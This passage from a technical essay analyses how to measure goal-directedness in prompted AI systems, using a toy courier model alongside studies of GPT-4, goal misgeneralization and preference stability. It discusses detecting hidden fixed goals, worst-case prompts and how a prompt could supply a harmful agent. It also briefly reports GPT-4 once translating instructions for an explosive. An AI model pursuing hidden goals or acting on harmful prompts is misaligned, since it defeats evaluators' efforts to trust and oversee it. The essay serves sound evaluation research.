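These results show that GPT-4, given this instruction, behaves as if it wants the user to say "banana", but not that it has any lasting interest in bananas. The edits changed what the user had already said but kept the instruction the same. To find out whether the goal came from the instruction, we would have to change the instruction too. If the prompt named "apple" instead, a system that takes its goal from its prompt should stop when the user mentions an apple and carry on when the user mentions a banana, while a system with a fixed interest in bananas would do the reverse.

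Some of GPT-4's apparent intentions come from its training. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin, and it told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. There was no ambulance, but GPT-4, like the courier with the note, could respond only to what the prompt told it.

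This makes the test harder to interpret for a system that takes its goal from a prompt, because the prompt also supplies its information about the world. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user claimed to know already.

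Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the edit changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the explicit mention led it to weigh harmlessness above helpfulness, in which case the edit changed its goal. The test assumes that an edit guarantees the outcome and changes nothing else, which is often difficult to arrange for a language model.

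The evidence is also thin, because the paper presents one exchange for each condition, all with GPT-4, and counts any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of policy. A model that samples its replies at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a convincing test would need many replies in each condition. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet their definition's assumption that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way.

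## Scoring over all prompts

Ward and colleagues' results apply to GPT-4 under the instructions they gave it. A claim about the model itself has to cover the other instructions it might receive. The simplest approach is to ask what holds under every prompt, without deciding how often each one comes up. But "goal-directed under every prompt" has more than one meaning, and the follower satisfies only some of them.

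### Three claims about every prompt

Let s(U, g) be the signed MEG of π_g for a utility function U over location, which is negative when the courier does worse than chance. Only utility functions that prefer one side to the other matter here, because every courier scores 0 for indifference. We can then score three claims:

- The system pursues one and the same goal under every prompt: max_U min_g s(U, g).
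- Under every prompt the system pursues some goal, possibly a new one each time: min_g max_U s(U, g).
- Under every prompt the system pursues the goal that the prompt names: min_g s(U_g, g), where U_g prefers the side named by g.

We write "every prompt" as a minimum over prompts, because one failure makes the claim false, and "some goal" as a maximum over goals, because one goal that fits is enough. The order of the two changes what we measure. If we choose the goal U before the prompt g, the same goal has to fit every prompt, whereas choosing U after g lets us pick a new goal for each prompt.

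| Courier | One goal under every prompt | Some goal under every prompt | The named goal under every prompt | One goal under every prompt, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Fixed mover | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Contrarian | −0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fixed mover has a goal of its own, and only the follower reliably pursues the goal its prompt names. A system can't do both unless all its prompts name the same goal. Calling a model goal-directed under every prompt may therefore be a warning that it has its own goal or praise for reliably pursuing the goal it is given. The claim that it always pursues some goal is much weaker than either of these, and in the corridor it means only that the courier doesn't act at random.

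The coin-tosser scores higher than the fixed mover at pursuing the named goal, although each carries out half its instructions, because the minimum depends only on the worst prompt. The fixed mover always fails when told "right", while the coin-tosser has an even chance of succeeding whichever word it is given.

The last column shows why the sign is necessary. When we score each prompt separately, MEG fits a separate rationality parameter β to each, and β can be negative. For the goal of being on the left, an infinitely large positive β predicts the follower's step after "left", and an infinitely large negative β predicts its step after "right". The follower therefore counts as a courier with one goal under all prompts, which it pursues perfectly after "left" and avoids perfectly after "right". With ten places, a perfect follower still gets an unsigned score of 0.693, out of a possible 2.30,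 under every instruction for the goal of being in one of the first five. In the corridor, requiring the same β for every prompt, as the fixed-goal score does, would also prevent this.

### When the prompt contains the agent

A weaker test is whether at least one prompt makes the system goal-directed. This seems to suit anyone who wants to know whether a model is only a tool, since one sentence might be enough to turn it into an agent. But a program interpreter also passes, because it plays to win when given a chess program and heads for the exit when given a maze-solving program. By this test, every general-purpose computer is as goal-directed as the best program that anyone could run on it.

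Prompted language models are open to the same objection. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite Transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. That includes the decision rule of any agent that a computer could run. The theorem only shows that such a Transformer exists, and a trained model may be far less flexible. But if this Transformer passes a test for every computable agent, the test mostly measures the prompt.

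The natural reply is to subtract the length of the prompt from the system's total MEG. Suppose a maze has 1,000 rooms, so naming one takes about 10 bits. Each trip starts from a different place and requires 20 choices between two passages, and only one series of choices leads to the named room. A courier that always arrives has a MEG of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, for each trip. We can do the subtraction for three systems: a planner that needs only the name of the room, a route-follower that needs a list of turns for every trip, and an interpreter whose prompt contains a 5,000-bit planning program and the name.

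| System | Length of prompt (bits) | Net score after 1 trip | Net score after 300 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 | 10 | 5,990 |
| Route-follower | 20 per trip | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a planning program | 5,010 | −4,990 | 990 |

The charge works very well on the route-follower, whose net score never rises above zero. The interpreter's net score still turns positive at the 251st trip, because the planning program counts only once while the evidence grows with every trip. So a positive net score doesn't show that the system does its own planning. The gap between the planner's score and the interpreter's is more informative. It stays at 5,000 bits however long the record is, which is the size of the part of the agent that the prompt had to supply.

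A simple penalty on prompt length is also unfair to systems given complicated goals, which can need long prompts to state. It would be better to penalize only what the prompt contains beyond a statement of the goal. This would require a description length for the goal itself, which depends on the choice of programming language.

None of the measures described so far subtracts the length of a prompt. Those that mention length penalise the length of the goal's description instead, as Orseau and colleagues do with their weights. A forum post, *Goals and short descriptions*, similarly treats a reward function that is simple relative to the size of the environment as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. Its example is a maze in which the reward depends only on recognising the exit, so the same short procedure also works in larger mazes. This suggests checking prompts by enlarging the maze without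 changing the prompt. The list of turns then no longer works, but the planner and the interpreter with its planning program both still reach the exit, so the check does not distinguish between those two.

Another possible measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches the room as reliably as the system does, minus the length of the goal. This would give the planner and the interpreter the same score, because they behave identically once each has its prompt. To separate them, a measure has to depend on what was in the prompt.

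### An instruction to toss a coin

Scoring over every prompt errs in the opposite direction, because it can lower a system's score for obeying its prompt. Suppose that the card reads "toss a coin and let it decide". The follower obeys, so it moves at random on that trip. MacDermott and colleagues proved that random moves always score 0, so the follower's minimum score for pursuing some goal drops from 0.693 to 0. The fixed mover ignores the card, goes left and keeps its score of 0.693.

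No utility function over location makes an even chance of going left or right the single best policy, so there is no suitable U_g for this card. If the courier goes left with probability q, its expected utility is q U(left) + (1 − q) U(right), which is linear in q. It is therefore highest at q = 0 or q = 1, unless U(left) and U(right) are equal, in which case every policy is equally good.

The obvious fix is to consider only prompts that name a goal. This seems to work in the corridor example, where two cards clearly name one and the third clearly doesn't, but for real prompts someone has to decide which ones count. That decision has to rest on what the words mean to the people who use them, not on how the system responds. Otherwise, a defender of the fixed mover could say that "right" names no goal for this courier, so it has never disobeyed.

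Even among prompts that name a goal, some are awkward to score. "Go anywhere you like" still reduces every courier's score to 0. "Be on both sides at once" names a goal that nobody can achieve. "Go left. Ignore the last sentence" gives an instruction and then withdraws it. Harmful requests are the hardest case. A model that refuses to help with an explosive is not pursuing the goal that the prompt names, so one proper refusal can sharply lower its minimum score over all goal-naming prompts. To avoid this, the analyst has to leave out requests that a system ought to refuse, so choosing the set of prompts requires an ethical judgement as well as a linguistic one.

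### A theorem about every goal in a class

A formal language for goals removes many of these difficulties. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use one in *General agents contain world models* to prove a theorem about agents that do well at every goal in a large class. A basic goal in their model specifies which states or actions count as success and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can allow several sequences as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth.

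The agent is a rule that chooses an action from the history so far and the goal. Its failure rate δ has to satisfy the following inequality for every goal of depth n or less:

P(goal achieved by the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(goal achieved by any policy)

This is the claim that the system pursues the named goal under every prompt, with success measured against the best any policy could do. Goals that no policy can achieve, or that no policy can fail, don't affect whether the claim holds, because every policy satisfies the inequality for them. The coin-toss card is excluded because a formula in this language is true or false of a single course of events, and a single course of events can't be random.

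The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent can work out how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n > 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard and still contain very little information about rare events.

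The proof uses instructions that offer a choice, which we can illustrate by adapting the courier example. Suppose that the floor is slippery, that a step to the left succeeds with probability 0.7, and that the courier returns to the middle after each attempt. We tell it to make ten attempts. It must either raise its left hand first and then succeed at most r times, or raise its right hand first and then succeed more than r times. When r = 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with probability 0.65. When r = 7, "at most seven" is better, with probability 0.62. A courier that always takes the better bet therefore switches from its right hand to its left at r = 7, which tells us that a step to the left succeeds about seven times in ten. A courier with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8. With more attempts, the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability.

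The theorem does not require every goal in the class. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only n of these either-or goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) calculates that the number of goals in the full class grows doubly exponentially with depth. He proves a version of the theorem for goals with only two alternatives, whose number grows singly exponentially.

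The depth of the goals matters more than their number. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step, even if its choices give no information about the exact probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. The original follower takes one step and stops, so its perfect obedience is no evidence that it has a model of anything.

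The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes removes both assumptions when δ is below one half. At one half his method fails, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets already succeeds at least half as often as the best policy. In his result for hidden states, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has, an oddity he discusses.

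Requiring a failure rate to hold for every goal is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 some sufficiently deep goal breaks the inequality. Small errors can compound. For example, an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of a series of independent sub-goals does less than half as well as possible at 69 of them in a row. The minimum over goals of every depth would therefore show only that the agent is imperfect. Lu and colleagues instead give guarantees for one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

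Richens and colleagues met the same problem in their experiments. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. Yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at roughly the rate the theorem gives for agents that satisfy the assumption. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for average performance and stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test.

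Richens and colleagues say that their class of goals includes instruction following. This is true of instructions already translated into formulas, but the theorem does not cover the translation. A model might succeed at every formal goal and still misread half of the English sentences that express them. The theorem also separates the goal from the agent's information about the world, whereas a user's prompt usually contains both. Finally, a language model that writes to people has no short list of states from which to build the either-or goals.

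The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds and derives what its policy must then contain, so it isn't a test of goal-directedness either. A contrarian on the slippery floor, which always takes the worse bet, would switch bets at the same r as the follower, so its choices reveal the same probability. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

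An earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes with enough of these changes.

### The largest score or the smallest

Which extreme matters depends on what we want to know. Suppose something fragile stands at the left end of the corridor. To claim that the courier is safe, we must show that no prompt makes it aim for the object, so we need the largest signed score for being on the left under any prompt. The follower, the fixed mover and the contrarian all have a maximum of 0.693. The contrarian is no safer than the follower, since anyone who wants it on the left can say "right". The coin-tosser has a maximum of 0 but still hits the object on half its trips, so a low maximum rules out only harm that the system aims at, not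 accidents.

The interpreter is less of a problem here, because it makes no difference to the owner of the fragile object whether the planning came from the parameters or the prompt. No computer could satisfy a safety claim about literally all prompts, so in practice the claim has to be about prompts that someone could plausibly write. The length penalty helps with this because it indicates how much of the harmful agent an attacker would have to supply in the prompt.

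Someone who wants to rely on the courier needs to know its lowest score for the goal named in the instruction, across all the instructions customers are allowed to give. To look for a hidden goal, an evaluator needs the highest score that any single goal gets across all prompts, which is in the first column of the table.

Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, and a finite set of tests bounds each of these quantities from one side only. An untested prompt can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the largest score found so far is a lower bound on the maximum. Likewise, the smallest score found so far is an upper bound on the minimum. One bad prompt can therefore refute a claim that a model is safe or reliable, but good results on the prompts tested so far can't prove it. Finite tests can also suggest a hidden goal where there is none, because a follower tested only with the prompt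 "left" behaves exactly like a fixed mover.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how the best and worst scores of Llama-2-70B-chat change as more paraphrases of each request are tested. With one paraphrase per request, the average score is 29.18. With eleven, the worst scores average 9.38 and the best average 54.86. The changes become smaller as paraphrases are added, and the paper treats the values as nearly converged. But the eleventh paraphrase still lowers the worst score by about 5 percent, and convergence among ordinary paraphrases doesn't show how the model would score on a different kind of prompt.

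These one-sided bounds also assume that we know each prompt's score exactly. If we estimate the scores from a few trips, the largest estimate can be higher than the true maximum. For example, if we try the coin-tosser on 100 prompts, with five trips for each, there is about a 96 percent chance that it goes left on all five trips for at least one prompt. A careless analyst would report that such a prompt gives it a goal. Running that prompt again on fresh trips would correct the mistake.

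Random sampling does support a positive conclusion, though a weaker one. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of prompts would produce one. That bound applies only to the distribution we drew the prompts from.

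## Scoring over a chosen distribution of prompts

An analyst can choose a distribution of prompts and report the average score over it, instead of trying to cover every prompt. This average is much easier to estimate than a maximum or minimum over all prompts, but it depends on the distribution as well as the system.

### From an even mix to a single word

Suppose that customers say "left" with probability q and "right" otherwise. The best fixed-goal prediction for the follower is then "left" with probability q every time. If H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of the word in nats, the follower's best fixed-goal score is

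ln 2 − H(q)

The fixed mover gets the same number for the instruction-match utility. It always goes left, and the customer asks for left on a share q of trips, so the best prediction is that it obeys with probability q.

| q | Follower, best fixed goal | Follower, instruction-match | Fixed mover, best fixed goal | Fixed mover, instruction-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
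| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At q = 0.9, most prompts say "left", so the follower gets more than half the maximum score for wanting to be on the left, although it has no such preference. The fixed mover looks fairly obedient for the same reason. If customers said "left" only 10 percent of the time, its signed score would fall from 0.368 to −0.368, and it would look defiant.

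In the last row, the two couriers are indistinguishable because nobody tells them "right". Neither more trips nor a better measure of behaviour would help. At q = 0.99 the difference is detectable but easy to miss, since more than a third of 100-trip records would contain no "right".

The CoinRun agents that Ward and colleagues discussed posed a similar problem, because their training levels fitted two goals equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such agents and also trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. CoinRun agents trained with more varied coin positions made this kind of mistake less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level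 collected coins placed anywhere. These experiments varied the training, but the choice of test levels matters for a similar reason. An evaluator who tested the mouse only in its training mazes could not have told whether its goal was the cheese or the corner.

### The gap between the two scores

In the corridor example, the fixed-goal score and the prompt-by-prompt score differ by the mutual information between the word and the move. The same is true for any number of instructions and any prompt distribution, if each action leads to a different outcome.

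Suppose there are n actions. With a suitable utility function, a fixed goal can predict any probabilities p(d) for the actions, for example by setting U(d) = ln p(d) and β = 1, but it has to predict the same ones after every instruction. The most accurate choice is the system's overall distribution of actions, π̄(d) = Σ_g P(g) π_g(d). This gives a score of ln n − H(D). If the goal may change with the prompt, the best prediction after instruction g is π_g itself, and the average over prompts is ln n − H(D | G). The gap is

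I(G; D) = H(D) − H(D | G) = Σ_g P(g) Σ_d π_g(d) ln(π_g(d) / π̄(d))

This mutual information is zero if and only if the system acts in the same way after every instruction that ever comes up.

The last expression in the formula also gives each instruction's contribution to the gap. For the follower at q = 0.9, the gap is 0.325, of which "left" contributes 0.9 ln(1/0.9), or 0.095, and "right" contributes 0.1 ln 10, or 0.230. So "right", which customers use on one trip in ten, provides about 70 percent of the evidence that the follower responds to the instruction.

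The gap can't exceed the entropy of the instruction, so a lopsided distribution limits it for every system. The follower's gap is 0.693 for an even mix and 0 at q = 1, where we can't learn anything about the courier from the gap. Dividing the gap by this entropy corrects for the limit. The follower then scores 1 for every q strictly between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the ratio is 0/0, which is correctly undefined because the instruction never varies.

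Even after this correction, the contrarian has the same gap as the follower at every q, so the gap measures how much a system depends on the prompt, not whether it obeys it.

### What an average hides

Two more couriers can behave differently and still have the same average score. One obeys perfectly on 10 percent of prompts and tosses a coin on the rest, so it scores 0.693 on the former and 0 on the latter, for an average of 0.069. The other obeys 68.4 percent of the time whatever the prompt, so it scores 0.069 on every prompt.

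The first courier is completely dependable on some requests, while the second isn't dependable on any. If the requests the first always obeys include harmful ones, such as knocking over something fragile, its low average score is no reassurance. The first also obeys less often overall, on 55 percent of trips. It still gets the same score as the second because the score rises more steeply as obedience increases. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.020, while going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.325. If the first courier obeyed every prompt 55 percent of the time, it would score only 0.005.

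This suggests a simple check, which is to score the instruction-match utility with one rationality parameter for all prompts instead of a separate one for each. The first courier then scores 0.005, and the second still scores 0.069. A per-prompt average well above this pooled score is a sign that the system obeys some prompts more reliably than others.

Another problem is that signed scores can cancel when averaged. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, the fixed mover scores 0.693 after "left" and −0.693 after "right", so it averages 0, the same as the coin-tosser.

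Small samples can also greatly inflate the average. Suppose an analyst runs the coin-tosser for five trips on each of many prompts and fits the rationality parameter separately for each prompt. Some sets of trips will lean towards obedience and others towards defiance by chance, and both count as evidence of a goal under the unsigned score. The expected average is 0.116, which is higher than the true score of either courier above. With one trip per prompt, it is 0.693, the maximum. To avoid this, the analyst can fit the parameter on some trips and score the prediction on others.

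### Logs or a coin toss

A natural source of prompts is the deployment log, the record of what users asked. Its distribution is the only suitable one for measuring how often customers get what they want. But logs are often unbalanced, and even one with equal numbers of each word can be misleading.

Suppose a lamp lights the end of the corridor where a parcel is waiting, and customers always name the lit end. A courier that can't read and just heads for the light will carry out every instruction in the log. It scores 0.693 on the instruction-match utility, and the gap between its prompt-by-prompt and fixed-goal scores is also 0.693, as for the follower.

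The experimenter writes the prompt, so she can fix this by choosing the word with a coin toss, independently of the lamp. Since nothing in the corridor affects the coin, any remaining dependence of the move on the word must be an effect of the word. The light-seeker now carries out half its instructions and scores 0, while the follower still scores 0.693. Random assignment is easier with a prompted model than with an animal, because anyone can give a model a random instruction but it is hard to give an animal a random desire.

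An even mix is also close to the most informative one, at least in the corridor. For the lopsided courier, which always obeys "left" but obeys "right" only 80 percent of the time, an even mix gives a gap of 0.423, and the highest gap any mix gives is 0.429, with "left" on about 56 percent of trips.

The experimenter still has to decide whether to give equal weight to phrases or to goals. If her list contains "left", "go left", "the left side" and "right", and she gives each phrase the same weight, then q = 0.75 and the follower scores 0.131 for the goal of being on the left. It would be better to give each goal the same weight and divide that weight among its phrasings, but for real prompts someone has to decide which phrasings express the same goal.

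A score from randomised prompts still depends on the distribution. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can change when the distribution does, and that a spurious goal may predict well on one distribution because it correlates with the true goal there. The coin toss breaks the correlations that the experimenter thought of, such as the one between word and lamp. It also produces situations that customers never create, such as a lit left end with the word "right". A model may respond to these unusual prompts in ways that it never would in use. It is best to report both scores, the randomised one as evidence of what the system responds to and the one from the logs as a description of the service.

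### Weighting prompts by simplicity

No experimenter can balance a design over every possible prompt. There are infinitely many, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, faced the same problem with environments. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

Here μ is an environment, and V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in it, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. The goal is implicit in the reward, so the measure already averages over goals. Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in just one fairly complicated environment.

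We could weight prompts in the same way, giving instruction g a weight proportional to 2^(−K(g)). Legg and Hutter don't propose this. Their main argument for weighting environments this way is that, by Occam's razor, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should bet on the simpler hypotheses, and a good test should reward it for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this argument even for environments. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to prompts, because the courier doesn't have to guess an instruction that the customer has just given it.

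The weighting also makes the score depend almost entirely on short prompts. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of complexity 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Under the same weighting, a prompt that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much. A request with two pages of background would hardly count, though people send language models many such requests.

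Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of programming language, or reference machine, can also change how agents compare, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the effect can be large without such a restriction. For any computable policy, they construct a weighting under which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under another such weighting, AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest score on the original definition, scores close to the minimum. They do this by putting about half of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from the favoured policy, much like the testing environment of McGregor and colleagues.

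That weighting is contrived, but a simpler one is enough in the corridor example. In a language where "right" takes ten more bits than "left", q is about 0.999. The follower then scores 0.685 for the goal of being on the left, only because of how someone chose to spell the words.

Nobody can compute K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) avoids this by generating random bits until they form a complete program, then testing the agent in the environment that the program describes. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to compute K. This could work for goals written in a formal language, like those of Richens and colleagues, but it wouldn't work for English, because random bits almost never form an English instruction.

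### Prompts chosen by an opponent

An opponent who chooses the prompts can get the lowest average by putting all the weight on the worst prompt, which makes the average equal to the minimum over prompts. Under a fixed-goal score, he can also make the follower look as if it has a goal of its own by saying "left" every time. A company can do the same to make its fixed mover look obedient, which is a good reason to distrust any score reported without its prompt distribution.

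A compromise is to let the opponent choose the distribution within limits. If q must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, he can't raise the follower's fixed-goal score or the fixed mover's instruction-match score above 0.020. This suits an evaluator who knows only roughly how people will use a system.

### How much wording matters in practice

Recent experiments have measured how much the preferences that language models express depend on the prompt. In most of them, the model chooses between two options without being given a goal, so the results bear mainly on the fixed-goal score, that is, on whether a model has preferences that stay the same across prompts.

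In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 prompts. They gave models each prompt with 200 pairs of names, in both orders, and did the same for numbers and invented cities. All five models in the main comparison shared some preferences. For example, they chose the larger of two numbers between 70 and 79 percent of the time. But small changes in wording strengthened or weakened other preferences, usually for no reason the researchers could find.

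Their 50 prompts all ask the same bare question in different words. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task around the question, so that a model might have to choose between two countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. They also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that models have coherent utilities which survive rephrasing and translation. The order of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied, and for the median pair the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

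The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either. In the country comparisons, it moved all five models towards the Global North, relative to each model's average over the five settings. An evaluator who uses only bare questions in effect sets q = 1 and puts all the weight on a rather unusual prompt. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. The follower's behaviour was ambiguous in the same way, because it could reflect either a new goal or new information.

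*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The experimenters made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Several models strongly favoured one position in the list, so the experimenters randomised the order and estimated this bias separately. With the bias removed, the models' preferences were fairly similar. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for kinds of question and between 0.5 and 0.6 for kinds of paid work. Randomising one irrelevant feature of the prompt thus made a stable pattern visible, although the study didn't vary the surrounding task as Trhlik and colleagues did.

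Averaging over both orders makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the two. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines this problem in forced-choice tests. It also gave eight models 18 dilemmas in two languages, and the models' choice probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that adding a clearly inferior third option routinely changed the odds between the first two.

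The measured effect of changing a prompt's language can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5, an old model, moved 2.125 points along the economic axis of a political questionnaire when the language changed. With a paraphrased questionnaire, the shift was −0.031. The researchers generated the paraphrases mechanically, by translating through German, to limit their own discretion over the wording. German was not one of the languages under study.

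An evaluator also cannot measure this sensitivity on one model and use the result to correct the scores of the rest. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

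## Conditional goal-directedness as a property of its own

Asking a model which of two countries it prefers tests for goals that persist across prompts, but not for how well the model pursues a goal it is given. The third repair is to report these separately, with one score for the best fixed goal and another for conditional goal-directedness, the degree to which a system pursues the goal in its instruction.

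### What a definition has to settle

A definition of conditional goal-directedness has four parts:

- a class of goals, which determines which instructions count
- a map that takes each instruction g to a utility function U_g over outcomes
- a score for how well π_g pursues U_g
- a rule for combining these scores, such as their minimum or their average over a prompt distribution

In the corridor, the class contains "left" and "right" but not "toss a coin", and the map assigns "left" a utility function that is higher on the left-hand side. The analyst has to choose the map before looking at the behaviour. Otherwise she could swap the meanings of "left" and "right", and the contrarian would look perfectly obedient.

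The condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem has all four parts. Its goals are formulas, and its rule is the minimum. Its score is the agent's chance of success divided by the best possible chance. This suits their theorem, but as a measure it overrates the coin-tosser, which gets 0.5 in the corridor while ignoring its instructions.

### Return above random

Everitt and colleagues avoid this by subtracting what random behaviour would earn. They define goal-directedness for agents that take a task as part of their input:

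GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max_(π′ in Π_c) E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

R_π is the return (total reward) that policy π earns on the task, and π₀ is the policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Π_c is the set of policies with the agent's level of relevant capability, c. The score is the agent's gain over random behaviour divided by the gain it would make by using its capabilities fully. It is 1 for full use, 0 for random performance and negative for anything worse.

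Suppose a courier earns 1 for going to the side named on the card and −1 for going to the other side. Moving at random earns 0 on average. If all the couriers can read the card and reach either side, a courier that fully used its capabilities would earn 1, so each courier's score is its average return.

| Courier | Score when "left" comes half the time | Score when "left" comes 90 percent of the time |
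|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed mover | 0 | 0.8 |
| Contrarian | −1 | −1 |
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 |

The fixed mover earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the last column because customers mostly ask for what it does anyway, so this score depends on the prompt distribution too. It also depends on why the fixed mover ignores the card. If it couldn't read, always going left would be the best it could do when 90 percent of cards say "left", and it would score 0.8/0.8 = 1. If the cards were evenly split, it could do no better than random behaviour, and its score would be 0/0.

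The formula treats broad instructions more fairly than MEG does. With ten places, an obedient courier has a GD of 1 for both "go to the third place" and "go to any of the first five", because the formula divides the courier's gain by the gain available under the same instruction. "Go anywhere you like" gives 0/0, which is reasonable because nobody can disobey that instruction.

Negative scores are harder to compare because the score for complete disobedience depends on the task. In the corridor, it is −1. If there are ten places and the reward is 1 for reaching the named place and 0 otherwise, a courier that never goes where it is told scores (0 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = −0.11. This is close to zero because a courier moving at random would also miss the named place nine times out of ten.

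The order of averaging and dividing matters as well. Suppose that full success is worth 10 points on one task and 1 point on another, and that random behaviour earns nothing on either. A courier that does the 10-point task perfectly and makes no progress on the other scores 10/11, or 0.91, if we add up the returns before dividing by the maximum total. If we score each task first and then average, it gets 0.5. The second method is better for comparing obedience across instructions, because the first result changes when one task's reward is measured in different units.

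### A courier that misreads its card

Another courier misreads 10 percent of its cards, even when reading is its only task. If it fully used its capabilities, it would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per trip. It always goes to the destination it thinks is on the card, so it earns 0.8 and scores 0.8/0.8 = 1. But its MEG for the instruction-match utility is only ln 2 − H(0.9) = 0.368.

A careless courier reads every card correctly in a reading test but goes to the wrong side on 10 percent of its trips. Its MEG is also 0.368, because the hypothesis that it wants the instruction carried out predicts its moves exactly as well as it predicts the misreader's. Its GD is 0.8/1 = 0.8. MEG measures how much evidence of the goal the courier's behaviour gives, while GD measures how much of its ability the courier applies to the goal. A customer wondering whether a parcel will arrive should treat the two couriers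 alike, but their employer should not, because the misreader needs help with reading and the careless courier needs to pay more attention.

Redrawing the diagram in the same way as for the mouse that follows a faint smell would raise the misreader's MEG to 0.693. GD can also allow for poor planning if planning ability can be tested separately.

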